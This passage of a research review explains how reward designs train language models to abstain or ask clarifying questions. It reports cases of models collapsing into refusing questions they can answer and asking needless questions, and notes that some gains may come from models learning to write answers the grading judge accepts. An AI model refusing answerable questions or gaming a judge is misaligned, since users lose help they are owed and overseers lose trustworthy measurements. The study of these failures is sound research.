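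| Qwen2.5-7B search agent | Right | Refused | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no reward for refusing | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| From scratch, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| From scratch, adjusted reward, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| After example searches, no reward for refusing | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After example searches, fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
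| After example searches, adjusted reward, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

After training on 5,000 example searches from a stronger model, the adjusted reward cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 28% and lowered right answers by only 2.3 percentage points. This is the best trade-off of the three methods, but the result comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the method requires a separate pass through the training questions to estimate *p*. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the agent may refuse more often on topics the original model knew poorly, such as minority cultures.

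### How a rising reward can hide a collapse

Che and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a larger penalty for errors, which should make a model more selective, can instead make it stop answering altogether while its average reward rises.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, which puts the intended threshold at 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Suppose also that 80% of the training questions are hard and the rest are easy, and that the model has a 25% chance of getting each hard question right and a 95% chance for each easy one. Answering a hard question then scores −3.125 on average, and answering an easy one scores 0.725.

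| What the model does | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.8 × (−3.125) + 0.2 × 0.725 ≈ −2.36 |
| Refuses everything | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 0.2 × 0.725 ≈ 0.15 |

A model that begins by answering every question gains 2.36 points by declining them all, and would gain only another 0.15 by correctly choosing which ones to answer. A developer watching the average reward would see it climb towards zero and level off, much as it would in a successful run.

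The same weights control a model's willingness to answer every question, so the many updates that discourage answers to hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. If the model had a separate setting for each question, it would learn to refuse only the hard ones.

Developers usually count on a second force to prevent such drift. Reinforcement learning often includes an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by a quantity called the KL divergence. If the original model answered nearly everything, the anchor should pull it back towards answering. Che and colleagues showed why this fails. Let *P* be the probability that the model answers a question and *v* the internal score that determines it, with *P* = 1/(1 + e^−*v*). In the simplest case, training pushes *v* by

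*P*(1 − *P*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

where *m* is the average score for answering, *v*₀ is the original value of *v* and β is the strength of the anchor. Inside the brackets, an easy question has a positive *m*, and the anchor also pushes upwards once *v* has fallen below *v*₀. But *P*(1 − *P*) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts, so the reward and the anchor fade together. A stronger anchor barely helps at the strengths developers normally use. The model can eventually recover, but Che and colleagues calculated that this may take far longer than a normal training run.

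Some designs exempt the decision to decline from the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a special action for abandoning an answer partway through its reasoning. The penalty doesn't cover this action because the original model never had it.

### How GRPO can turn any penalty into 1

GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model has become so cautious that it abstains in seven of its eight attempts.

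| The one answer | Its score | Group average | Standard deviation | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty of 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, penalty of 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |

The larger penalty increases the standard deviation in proportion, so the increase in the penalty cancels out. A wrong answer now counts as much as a right one, and the threshold for answering falls from 0.82 to 0.5, so training encourages the model to answer whenever it is right more than half the time.

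If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and the penalty for wrong answers is 4.5, answering scores 0.7 − 4.5 × 0.3 = −0.65 on average, so the model should abstain. But in groups with a single answer, GRPO pushes it to answer. As it answers more often, groups contain several answers, the penalty matters again and GRPO pushes it back towards abstaining. Its answer rate therefore settles at roughly one answer per group and depends more on the group size than on the penalty.

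The same arithmetic probably explains why Zhang and colleagues' agent stopped answering when it was rewarded only 0.05 for refusing. In a group of wrong answers and refusals, a refusal gets the same advantage whether it earns 0.05 or 0.9. It doesn't help either to discard groups in which every attempt scores the same and sample new ones, a common remedy for uninformative groups. Each update then changes the model more, but the change per attempt generated stays the same.

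### The collapse in trained models

Che and colleagues tested the first problem by fully training Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, 80% hard and 20% easy, with a penalty of 4.5. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, answer or refuse, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer. They used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, to rule out GRPO as the cause.

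On 500 easy questions outside the training set, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. The model could still answer correctly 94 to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to reply. When they repeated the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the signal from the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the updates from both the reward and the anchor had shrunk to almost zero, as the theory predicts.

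A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten updates, even though that model initially answered only about half of the questions it knew. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, then recovered between updates 6,300 and 7,900. The final median probability was 1.0 but the mean was 0.65, so the model still refused many questions that it could answer. Because this was only one run, it is weak evidence of when other runs would recover.

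The proof covers a simplified model that decides whether to answer based on a single bounded signal. It does not cover ordinary transformers, so the evidence for them comes from the full training runs. Those runs used one family of models and short factual questions, mixed so that answering everything was a losing strategy. Nobody has tested whether the same collapse happens when a model can refuse in its own words. Che and colleagues tested the GRPO effect only by training a four-parameter decision layer on top of a frozen model, and the measurements closely matched their predictions.

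### Answer in training, abstain in use

To address this, Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the developer later withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. The training score combines two points for a right answer with the Brier score for the reported confidence. Because the model always answers, every attempt provides a learning signal about what it knows. The developer can change the threshold without retraining.

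| Trained to report confidence | Coverage: start → end | Accuracy at the end | Brier error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three runs | 47% → 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run | 42% → 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The confidence threshold must stay out of the training score. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave every confidence below a threshold of 0.75 the same score, and the model's confidence settled at 0.7499, where it carried no information.

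The evidence for the remedy is weaker than the evidence for the problem. In these runs, a small added layer estimated confidence by reading the model's internal state, so the runs don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words. RLCR, described in the previous section, is better evidence of that, though its calibration was much worse on unfamiliar subjects. The remedy also suits gaps in the model's knowledge better than flawed requests. If a parent leaves out the child's weight, a model that must always answer has to invent one.

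### Why similar rewards have worked elsewhere

Wei and colleagues used a reward that a model can exploit by abstaining, but their models kept answering. Che and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a penalty of 1 leaves GRPO nothing to erase. The other is that the training questions may have been so easy, especially with documents, that answering all of them didn't lose points overall. Before training, Llama got more CRAG questions right than wrong when it had documents.

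The size of the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the run in *KARL* that ended in total abstention also used a penalty of 1. Pan and colleagues used the same three-way reward and batch size on CRAG, and the model didn't collapse into abstention. Question difficulty is a more promising explanation. Llama initially answered 39% of questions correctly and 55% incorrectly on Natural Questions, where the collapse occurred.

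Jha and colleagues' results fit this account well. When Granite had to choose an answer, it was right 47% of the time. It rarely abstained at a threshold of 0.375, but it abstained on 78% of questions at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.65. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, which is above every threshold they tried, and it never abstained on more than 41% of questions.

However, a model that starts with accuracy below the threshold won't necessarily collapse into refusing every question. Zhang and colleagues' agent was right about 55% of the time after its example searches, and a fixed reward of 0.8 for refusing set the threshold at 0.8. Yet it refused only 44% of questions. It may already have been good at telling easy questions from hard ones, or training may have ended before it drifted further toward refusing. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

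### What to log during training

Before the run, the developer should measure what share of the actual training questions the model gets right when it has to answer. If that share is below the threshold, answering everything loses points and the run is at risk. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is about 82%.

| What to log | Pattern that signals trouble |
|---|---|
| Average reward, with the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions | The reward rises towards the value of an abstention while right answers fall |
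| Coverage on a fixed set of questions the model can answer | It falls towards zero |
| Accuracy on the same set when the model has to answer | It stays high while coverage falls, so the model has lost its willingness to answer and kept its knowledge |
| Share of groups in which every attempt abstains | It approaches 100%, leaving nothing to learn from |
| Size of the updates from the reward and from the anchor | Both shrink towards zero together |
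| Answer rate on questions with a success rate between 0.5 and the threshold | It settles near one answer per group, which suggests that GRPO has erased the penalty |

The developer should check these after every update at first, because the collapse in Che and colleagues' runs took no more than ten updates. If coverage falls on questions the model can answer, it is better to return to an earlier copy of the model than to wait for a recovery. The next attempt could use a smaller penalty, include more questions the model can answer, or switch to training on reported confidence. If GRPO has cancelled the penalty's effect, the developer can stop dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

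## Rewarding clarifying questions: when to ask and what to ask

Abstaining ends the exchange, whereas a clarifying question takes some of the user's time but can still lead to a right answer. A reward for asking therefore has to balance that time against how much the user's reply is likely to change the answer.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a parent writes "She weighs 30", and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to pounds and 0.4 to kilograms. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one −1, answering for pounds scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the model first asks about the unit and the reply lets it answer correctly, it scores 1 minus the penalty for asking. Asking therefore scores higher if the penalty is below 0.8.

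Had the parent mentioned that the child is three, the chance of pounds might be 0.95. Answering would then be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and a question that cost more than 0.1 would be a nuisance. In general, if the likelier reading has probability *p* and a wrong answer loses λ points, asking pays when it costs less than

(1 + λ)(1 − *p*)

With a penalty of 9, which may suit a drug dose better, the limit at 0.95 rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

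The wording of the question matters too. If "Can you tell me more?" leads the parent to give the unit only half the time, the expected result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, before any penalty for asking. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the expected result of the best response after the reply, minus the expected result of the best response now. By this measure, asking about the unit is worth 0.8, the vague question is worth 0.4, and a question about the child's hair colour is worth nothing.

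### AskBench's reward, turn by turn

In AskBench, each altered request comes with a checklist of missing details or false claims. Zhao and colleagues used the checklist to reward every turn of a conversation. A judge model labels each message as a question or an answer and identifies which checklist items it covers.

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
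| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the items | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about every item | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

For example, a dosing request might omit both the child's weight and the strength of the syrup, with three turns allowed. A model that guesses immediately gets −2.0. A model that asks about the weight, then the strength, and then answers correctly gets 0.8 for each question and 1.0 for the answer.

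A model that asks for both details in its first message gets 1.0. The published formula then deducts 2.0 for any answer before the last turn, even if the user has already supplied everything. The model would lose less by asking an aimless question on the second turn and answering on the third. It might even gain by repeating its first question, because the formula counts the items that the latest question covers, even if the user has already addressed them.

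Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, one on missing details and one on false claims. In the table, "checklist resolved" is the share of answered conversations in which the model dealt with every checklist item before answering. "Needless questions" is the share of conversations in which the model asked at least one more question after every item had been dealt with.

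| Model | Missing details: accuracy | Checklist resolved | Needless questions | False claims: accuracy | Checklist resolved | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% | 73.0% | 60.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% | 84.0% | 74.9% | 2.5% |
| Trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
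| Trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |

Both small models overtook two much larger ones on missing details. The untrained model reached only 49.1% when prompted to ask for any missing information before answering. Training helped less on false claims. The model trained on them corrected them most thoroughly, but it was less accurate than the model trained on missing details and asked a needless question in nearly half of its conversations.

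Fine-tuning on example conversations from the same pipeline did worse than reinforcement learning. It raised accuracy on missing details to 42.5%, and the model asked needless questions in 11.1% of conversations. It also cut the model's score on HealthBench from 0.53 to 0.25, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 0.61.

The skill partly carried over to other kinds of question. On graduate-level science questions with missing details, the model trained on missing details improved from 9.0% to 46.3%. On QuestBench, a separate set of maths problems that each lack one fact, it improved from 32.0% to 53.9%.

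Some other gains are hard to believe. On complete medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6% for one trained model and 99.2% for the other, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.3%. Practice at asking and correcting shouldn't teach a 7-billion-parameter model that much medicine. The judge that supplied the training reward also graded these exams, so the models may have learned to write answers that this judge accepts. Three judges agreed on at least 96% of final answers in a check of 50 conversations, but those conversations came from the missing-details test. The judges agreed less often (60 to 80%) on which checklist items a question covered, and most of the reward depends on those judgments.

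### Does punishing early answers teach needless questions?

The usual evidence that it does comes from IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions for AI agents. In this test, mentioned earlier, direct answers to clear requests fell from 100% to 62.5% after training on missing details, and to 50% after training on false claims. All the published rates for clear instructions are multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have included only eight such instructions. If so, the number of direct answers fell from eight to five and four, which is suggestive but could easily have come out differently with other instructions.

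The needless questions in AskBench itself are stronger evidence, because each of its two tests has 400 conversations, but they can't show which part of the training caused the habit. It could have been the penalty for early answers or the lack of clear requests in training.

Penalizing a model for answering straight away is especially doubtful when the user has a false premise. A stricter version of AskBench requires the model to only ask in its first message and to answer in its second. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.0% on false claims here because it answered in its first message in 387 of 400 cases, although it corrected all the false claims about three-quarters of the time. If a parent believes that there is no daily limit on acetaminophen, the best response is to state the limit immediately, but AskBench's training reward would deduct two points for doing so.

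### Crediting a question by what the reply reveals

A checklist rewards a question for its topic. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead measured how much the user's reply helped. Their method, CIGAsk, keeps a frozen copy of the model and calculates how probable that copy finds the right answer with the reply and without it:

gain = log(probability with the reply) − log(probability without it)

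In one example, a user requests a company's "operating loss carryforward", but the accompanying table covers both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", and the simulated user repeated the request. The model then gave the wrong figure, 131,028. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, was told 2019 and gave the right figure, 73,260. If a user's reply like that raised the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain would be log 2, or about 0.69. The gain from the vague question would be roughly zero. CIGAsk multiplies the gain by 0.3 and credits it to the question alone, so that the rest of the conversation doesn't dilute the reward for a good question.

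The gain applies only when the model asks a question, so a second reward covers the decision to ask. If the dataset labels a request ambiguous, the model gets 0.3 for asking and −0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it gets −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly. A separate score measures how many words the final answer shares with the correct one.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about company accounts, with GPT-4o as the simulated user, and tested it on 1,952 others.

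| Training | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to ask or answer | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then reinforcement learning on answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With the gain added | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the ambiguity reward added | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

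Rewarding correct answers alone did not make the model ask clarifying questions, even after fine-tuning on about 1,300 conversations that contained them. The ambiguity reward had the largest effect on how often the model asked. The gain reward made the questions more useful. When the model asked a question, the average answer score was 0.768 with the gain reward and 0.700 without it.

Asking about 26% of clear requests is a bigger problem than it looks, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. In 1,000 requests from it, the Qwen model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be about clear requests. Gemma-2-9B, trained with the same recipe, had a similar answer score (0.774) but asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. The reward therefore does not always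 lead to over-asking, though each of these results comes from a single training run. The Qwen model asked for clarification on 5.6% of trivia questions and 9.4% of general-knowledge questions outside its training, and answered about as well as before.

Freezing the scorer seems to help. When the model being trained also scored its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward drifts as the model changes.

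### Crediting a pause by whether the task is then solved

In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the model missing information as part of the incentive to report that it was missing. Their method, GRIL, removes a sentence containing a number from a maths problem. If the model reports that it has insufficient information, the training program supplies the sentence and the model can solve the problem.

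In one problem, a woman earns $3 an hour, double at weekends, and works five hours each weekday. The problem leaves out her weekend hours. The untrained model noted that it needed them, but assumed four hours a day and answered $123. After training with GRIL, the model paused, was told that she works three hours a day at weekends, and answered $111.

On an incomplete problem, the model earns a reward of 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ for pausing, where *n* is the number of turns it has already used, and another 0.7 for the right answer. On a complete problem, it earns 1 for a right answer and loses 2 for a needless pause. The training mix contains equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems.

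| What the model does, ending with a right answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incomplete problem: pauses at once | 1.0 |
| Incomplete problem: guesses once, then pauses | 0.85 |
| Complete problem: answers directly | 1.0 |
| Complete problem: pauses first | −1.0 |

Under this scoring, guessing first on an incomplete problem lowers the reward by only 0.15, because the program rejects the guess and lets the model try again. Pausing on a complete problem lowers it by 2. A model that could always recover on its second turn would therefore gain from pausing first only if it were more than 2/2.15, or about 93%, sure that something was missing. A real user, however, may act on the guess before anyone rejects it.

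The results were still good. Qiu and colleagues compared GRIL against a prompt warning that information might be missing, and against supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

| Incomplete school maths problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B: noticed the gap | Qwen2.5-1.5B: solved | Qwen2.5-3B: noticed the gap | Qwen2.5-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% | 20.6% |
| Prompt | 45.7% | 21.0% | 81.5% | 54.9% |
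| Example responses | 64.6% | 31.6% | 90.3% | 62.7% |
| GRIL | 90.8% | 61.6% | 88.0% | 73.5% |

For the larger model, a prompt achieved most of the improvement in noticing gaps, and example responses did slightly better than GRIL. GRIL's main advantage for this model was in using the missing sentence once it was provided. On an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems, at least 96% of the trained models' pauses were justified, so they paused unnecessarily on only about 2 to 4% of the complete problems.

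The smaller model also improved on complete problems, from 52.0% to 69.7%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to proceed makes a model reason more carefully. But half of the training was on complete maths problems, and they didn't compare GRIL with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so practice at maths could explain the gain.

GRIL teaches a model when to pause but little about what to ask. The program detects a request for help by the words "insufficient information" and supplies the right sentence regardless of how the model describes what is missing. A version of the paper published at a 2026 conference adds a proof that pausing becomes the best action on incomplete problems. The proof depends on pausing earning more reward than answering, which is guaranteed only if the program can identify which problems are incomplete.

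### Crediting questions by how much they recover in a few turns

Many requests have no single right answer. Someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast may care about the food or, if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, about the table. Pranav M R and colleagues hid between 1 and 15 details of a long image description, let the model question a simulated user, and had it write a new description. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the new description. Training compared attempts at the same request, so the model got little credit for details it could easily guess, which would appear in most attempts.

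During training, the model, Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per hidden detail. One version trained with a patient user who answered every question, and another with an impatient user who might stop at any point. The test set had 78 descriptions.

| Share of hidden details recovered | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
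| Patient user, one question per detail | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |

The models hardly improved when they couldn't ask questions, so almost all of the gain came from asking better ones. With an impatient user, the model trained with patient users recovered 69.1%, slightly more than the 65.9% for the model trained with impatient users. Training under time pressure evidently didn't teach the model to ask the most valuable questions first.

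The models also did not learn when to stop asking, because training fixed the number of questions. When they could choose how many to ask, they usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

| Method | What earns credit | When to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | The reply makes the right answer more probable | Learned from ambiguity labels | Learned |
| GRIL | The model pauses early, then solves the problem | Learned from complete and incomplete problems | Barely learned |
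| Pranav M R and colleagues | Hidden details appear in the final result | Not learned | Learned |

All three methods require the developer to know the right answer or the missing detail in advance, so none can train a model directly on ordinary requests. CIGAsk suits questions with several possible answers, and the third method suits open-ended work such as design or writing. GRIL is the simplest of the three if the model already asks sensible questions but too rarely.

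### Questions that help with software

An agent that edits files or books flights can do more damage with a wrong assumption than a chatbot can, and its user may not see the mistake until the work is finished. When working on software, an agent can also ask for information the user doesn't have.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewrote 500 real software bug reports to leave out some details. A coding agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones. The researchers then estimated how strongly each kind of detail predicted success. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure were the strongest predictors, followed by guidance on how to write the fix, and then descriptions of the correct behaviour. The estimates overlap, so this order is tentative.

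They also examined which questions a user could answer, counting a question as answerable if the full report contained the information. For example, a person reporting a bug can respond to "Share the stack trace" because the trace is on their screen, but they probably don't know the answer to "What is the middleware execution order?", which is about the inside of the program.

Running the agent after every practice question would have been too expensive, since one attempt can take 30 steps. They therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, with four cheaper checks:

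1. The report doesn't already answer the question.
2. The question is specific to this bug and doesn't duplicate another.
3. The user can answer it.
4. It asks for a kind of detail that tends to help.

A set of questions that fails one check gets no credit for the later ones. The order of the checks matters because a question the report already answers would easily pass the third check.

| Help given to the coding agent | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
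|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| Questions from GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, example questions only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the third check | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the fourth check | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three bugs out of 250, so the two are level. The more important result is that CLARITI asked two fewer questions per bug, but only 37% of its questions were answerable. Without the answerability check, its questions barely helped, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unusable questions and replies clutter the agent's instructions.

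### Questions between tool calls

Some gaps appear only after an agent has started work, such as when a search for a customer's order returns nothing. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model to monitor an agent. After each tool result, the model either asks the user a question or stays silent before the agent's next action. Its reward is the increase in the average log-probability of the words in a description of the user's true goal. Silence earns zero, so a question that only adds distraction scores lower.

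They trained it on simulated shop customers and tested it on other shop tasks and on airline bookings. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model nearly five times larger asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%.

The gain is small partly because missing information wasn't the main obstacle. One agent succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained questioner and 18% when it had the user's full instructions from the start. As Deng and colleagues allowed more questions, that agent's success rate rose to a little over 21%, then levelled off or fell.

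Rewarding models for questions that merely look good gave mixed results. In Deng and colleagues' airline test, success fell to 13.2%, below the figure with no questions, when a judge model scored the wording of each question instead. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also used a judge's score for each question, along with a reward for correct format, and success at simulated bookings rose from 25.6% to 46.2%. Its judge scored relevance, specificity and whether the question moved the task forward, which may explain part of the difference. The airline test also had only 50 tasks, so a few failures could have produced its poor result.

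Deng and colleagues had the model being trained score its own questions, and its reward rose steadily. The same approach worked badly for Li and colleagues with CIGAsk. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to show whether a scorer that stays frozen during training is always better.

### When a question comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a missing detail loses its value during a long task. They inserted the detail as a message from the user after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the usual number of actions, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts.

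| Detail supplied | What the user wants produced | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns late that the user wanted a different report has to start again. An agent that lacks a data source can often find it by exploring, so early clarification from the user helps less, and its value declines more slowly as the task goes on.

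Gulati and colleagues conclude that details about the goal lose nearly all their value after the first 10% of a task, and that any detail supplied past the halfway point is worse than none, but their own results are less stark. Goal details still raised success from 40% to 50% when they arrived 30% of the way through. In software tasks, supplying a missing rule or limit helped even 90% of the way through, raising success from 56% to 68%. Some of these figures come from only a few tasks, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact cut-off.

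When agents could ask clarifying questions themselves, they tended to ask too late or not at all. Across 100 office tasks per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

GRIL's reward halves with each turn of delay, regardless of what information is missing. For a long task, a developer could instead make the credit fall faster for questions about the goal than for questions about data.

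### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated users that have the missing detail ready, answer willingly and don't tire unless programmed to. Their replies also shape what the model learns. If a simulated user reveals everything when asked "Can you tell me more?", the model gets as much reward for that vague question as for a precise one. Deng and colleagues therefore used a strict simulated user that gave information only in response to specific, relevant questions. Li and colleagues' simulated user also pushed back against vague questions and kept its replies under 20 words.

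Training also suffers when the simulated user answers questions incorrectly. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with two smaller models and checked eight conversations with each. The 7-billion-parameter user's answers matched its hidden intention in all eight, and training worked almost as well as before. The 3-billion-parameter user's answers matched in only one. For example, when asked which period it meant, it answered "Fiscal Year 2019", although its hidden intention was the change from the first quarter to the second. The model trained with this user asked clarifying questions for 46.2% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%, presumably because good questions so often received no reward.

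Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on less cooperative users. When the user's reply mixed the missing sentence with irrelevant chat, the smaller GRIL model solved 47.2% of problems, compared with 12.8% before training. When the user said something like "I don't know", the model responded acceptably 86.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% before training. Stopping is an acceptable response in a maths problem, but if a parent has no scales, a good assistant would ask for the child's age, which the label lists beside the weight. None of these rewards trains a model to look for another useful question when the user can't answer the first.

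Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their model with people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants looked at a picture, wrote a request that would reproduce it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Each person used the trained model for half their rounds and the untrained one for the other half, in random order.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
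| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity between the generated picture and the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model got better results with fewer questions, although its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers were 17 words longer. The improvement in similarity is statistically reliable but small, and the researchers didn't establish whether people were more satisfied with the pictures. People also didn't behave as the simulations had predicted. Simulated users lost patience on a fixed schedule, whereas people may have stopped once they felt they had said enough.

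CollabLLM (2025) trains a model on simulated future conversations, with a reward that combines task performance, efficiency and engagement. Its developers tested it with real users on open-ended writing tasks. Pranav M R and colleagues also mention UserRL, whose preliminary study had only five participants.

Participants in the picture study could look at the target whenever they liked, so they could answer almost any question about it, which made the model's task easier. People who ask an assistant for a report or a design often haven't decided what they want, and may first think about it when the assistant asks.

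## Rewarding a model for saying what is wrong with the question

A model can ask for a missing weight, but it usually needs to explain a false premise or a contradiction. A reward can encourage such explanations by giving little credit for a bare "I don't know" and more for a response that identifies the defect. Liang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to produce a model called Abstain-R1. They fine-tuned it on example responses, then trained it with GRPO on maths problems from the SUM collection described earlier. About 30% of these problems were unanswerable.

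| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Anything else | 0 |

In the problem that asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*, a model that assumes *y* is zero and answers 0.618 scores 0. It scores 0.3 if it says "I don't know" but asks about something irrelevant, and 1 if it points out that *y* is undefined. A small judge model decides whether the explanation matches a reference. Any response in the correct format also earns a separate point.

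Under GRPO, the effect of these numbers depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. Suppose that in five attempts the model invents a value three times, abstains once with an irrelevant question and names *y* once. The abstention gets an advantage of only 0.1, and the attempt that names *y* gets 1.9. But if the model abstains this way once and invents a value in the other four attempts, the abstention gets an advantage of 2.0. A model that never explains defects will therefore learn to abstain without explaining.

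### Detecting defects without admitting ignorance

On a question with nothing wrong with it, a wrong answer loses no points and "I don't know" loses one, so the model does best by always guessing. For example, if it has no idea whether a syrup contains sorbitol, it scores better by answering "yes" than by admitting it doesn't know.

The model can't be certain that a question is sound, however. Let *d* be the probability that it has a defect, *c* the chance that the model would explain that defect correctly, and *p* the chance that it would answer correctly if the question were sound. Abstaining scores higher on average when

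*d*(0.3 + 0.7*c*) > (1 − *d*)(1 + *p*)

If *p* is 0.5, the model should abstain when it is more than 60% sure that the question has a defect it can certainly explain, or more than 83% sure if it can't explain the defect. As *d* approaches zero, abstaining isn't worthwhile, however little the model knows about the answer. The reward therefore teaches a model to detect defects, and a developer who also wants the model to admit ignorance needs to add a penalty for wrong answers or a reward for accurate confidence.

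The format also works better for questions with missing details than for questions with false premises. One test question is whether an apple tree gives bananas or oranges. To earn the reward, a model must write "I don't know" before explaining that the tree gives neither, even though the model can answer the question. A parent who asks a question believing that acetaminophen has no daily limit would also get a reply that starts with "I don't know."

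### Where Abstain-R1's gains came from

Liang and colleagues tested the model on about 2,900 questions from several subjects, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged the explanations. All the prompts allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
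| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Example responses only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Abstain-R1 (both) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
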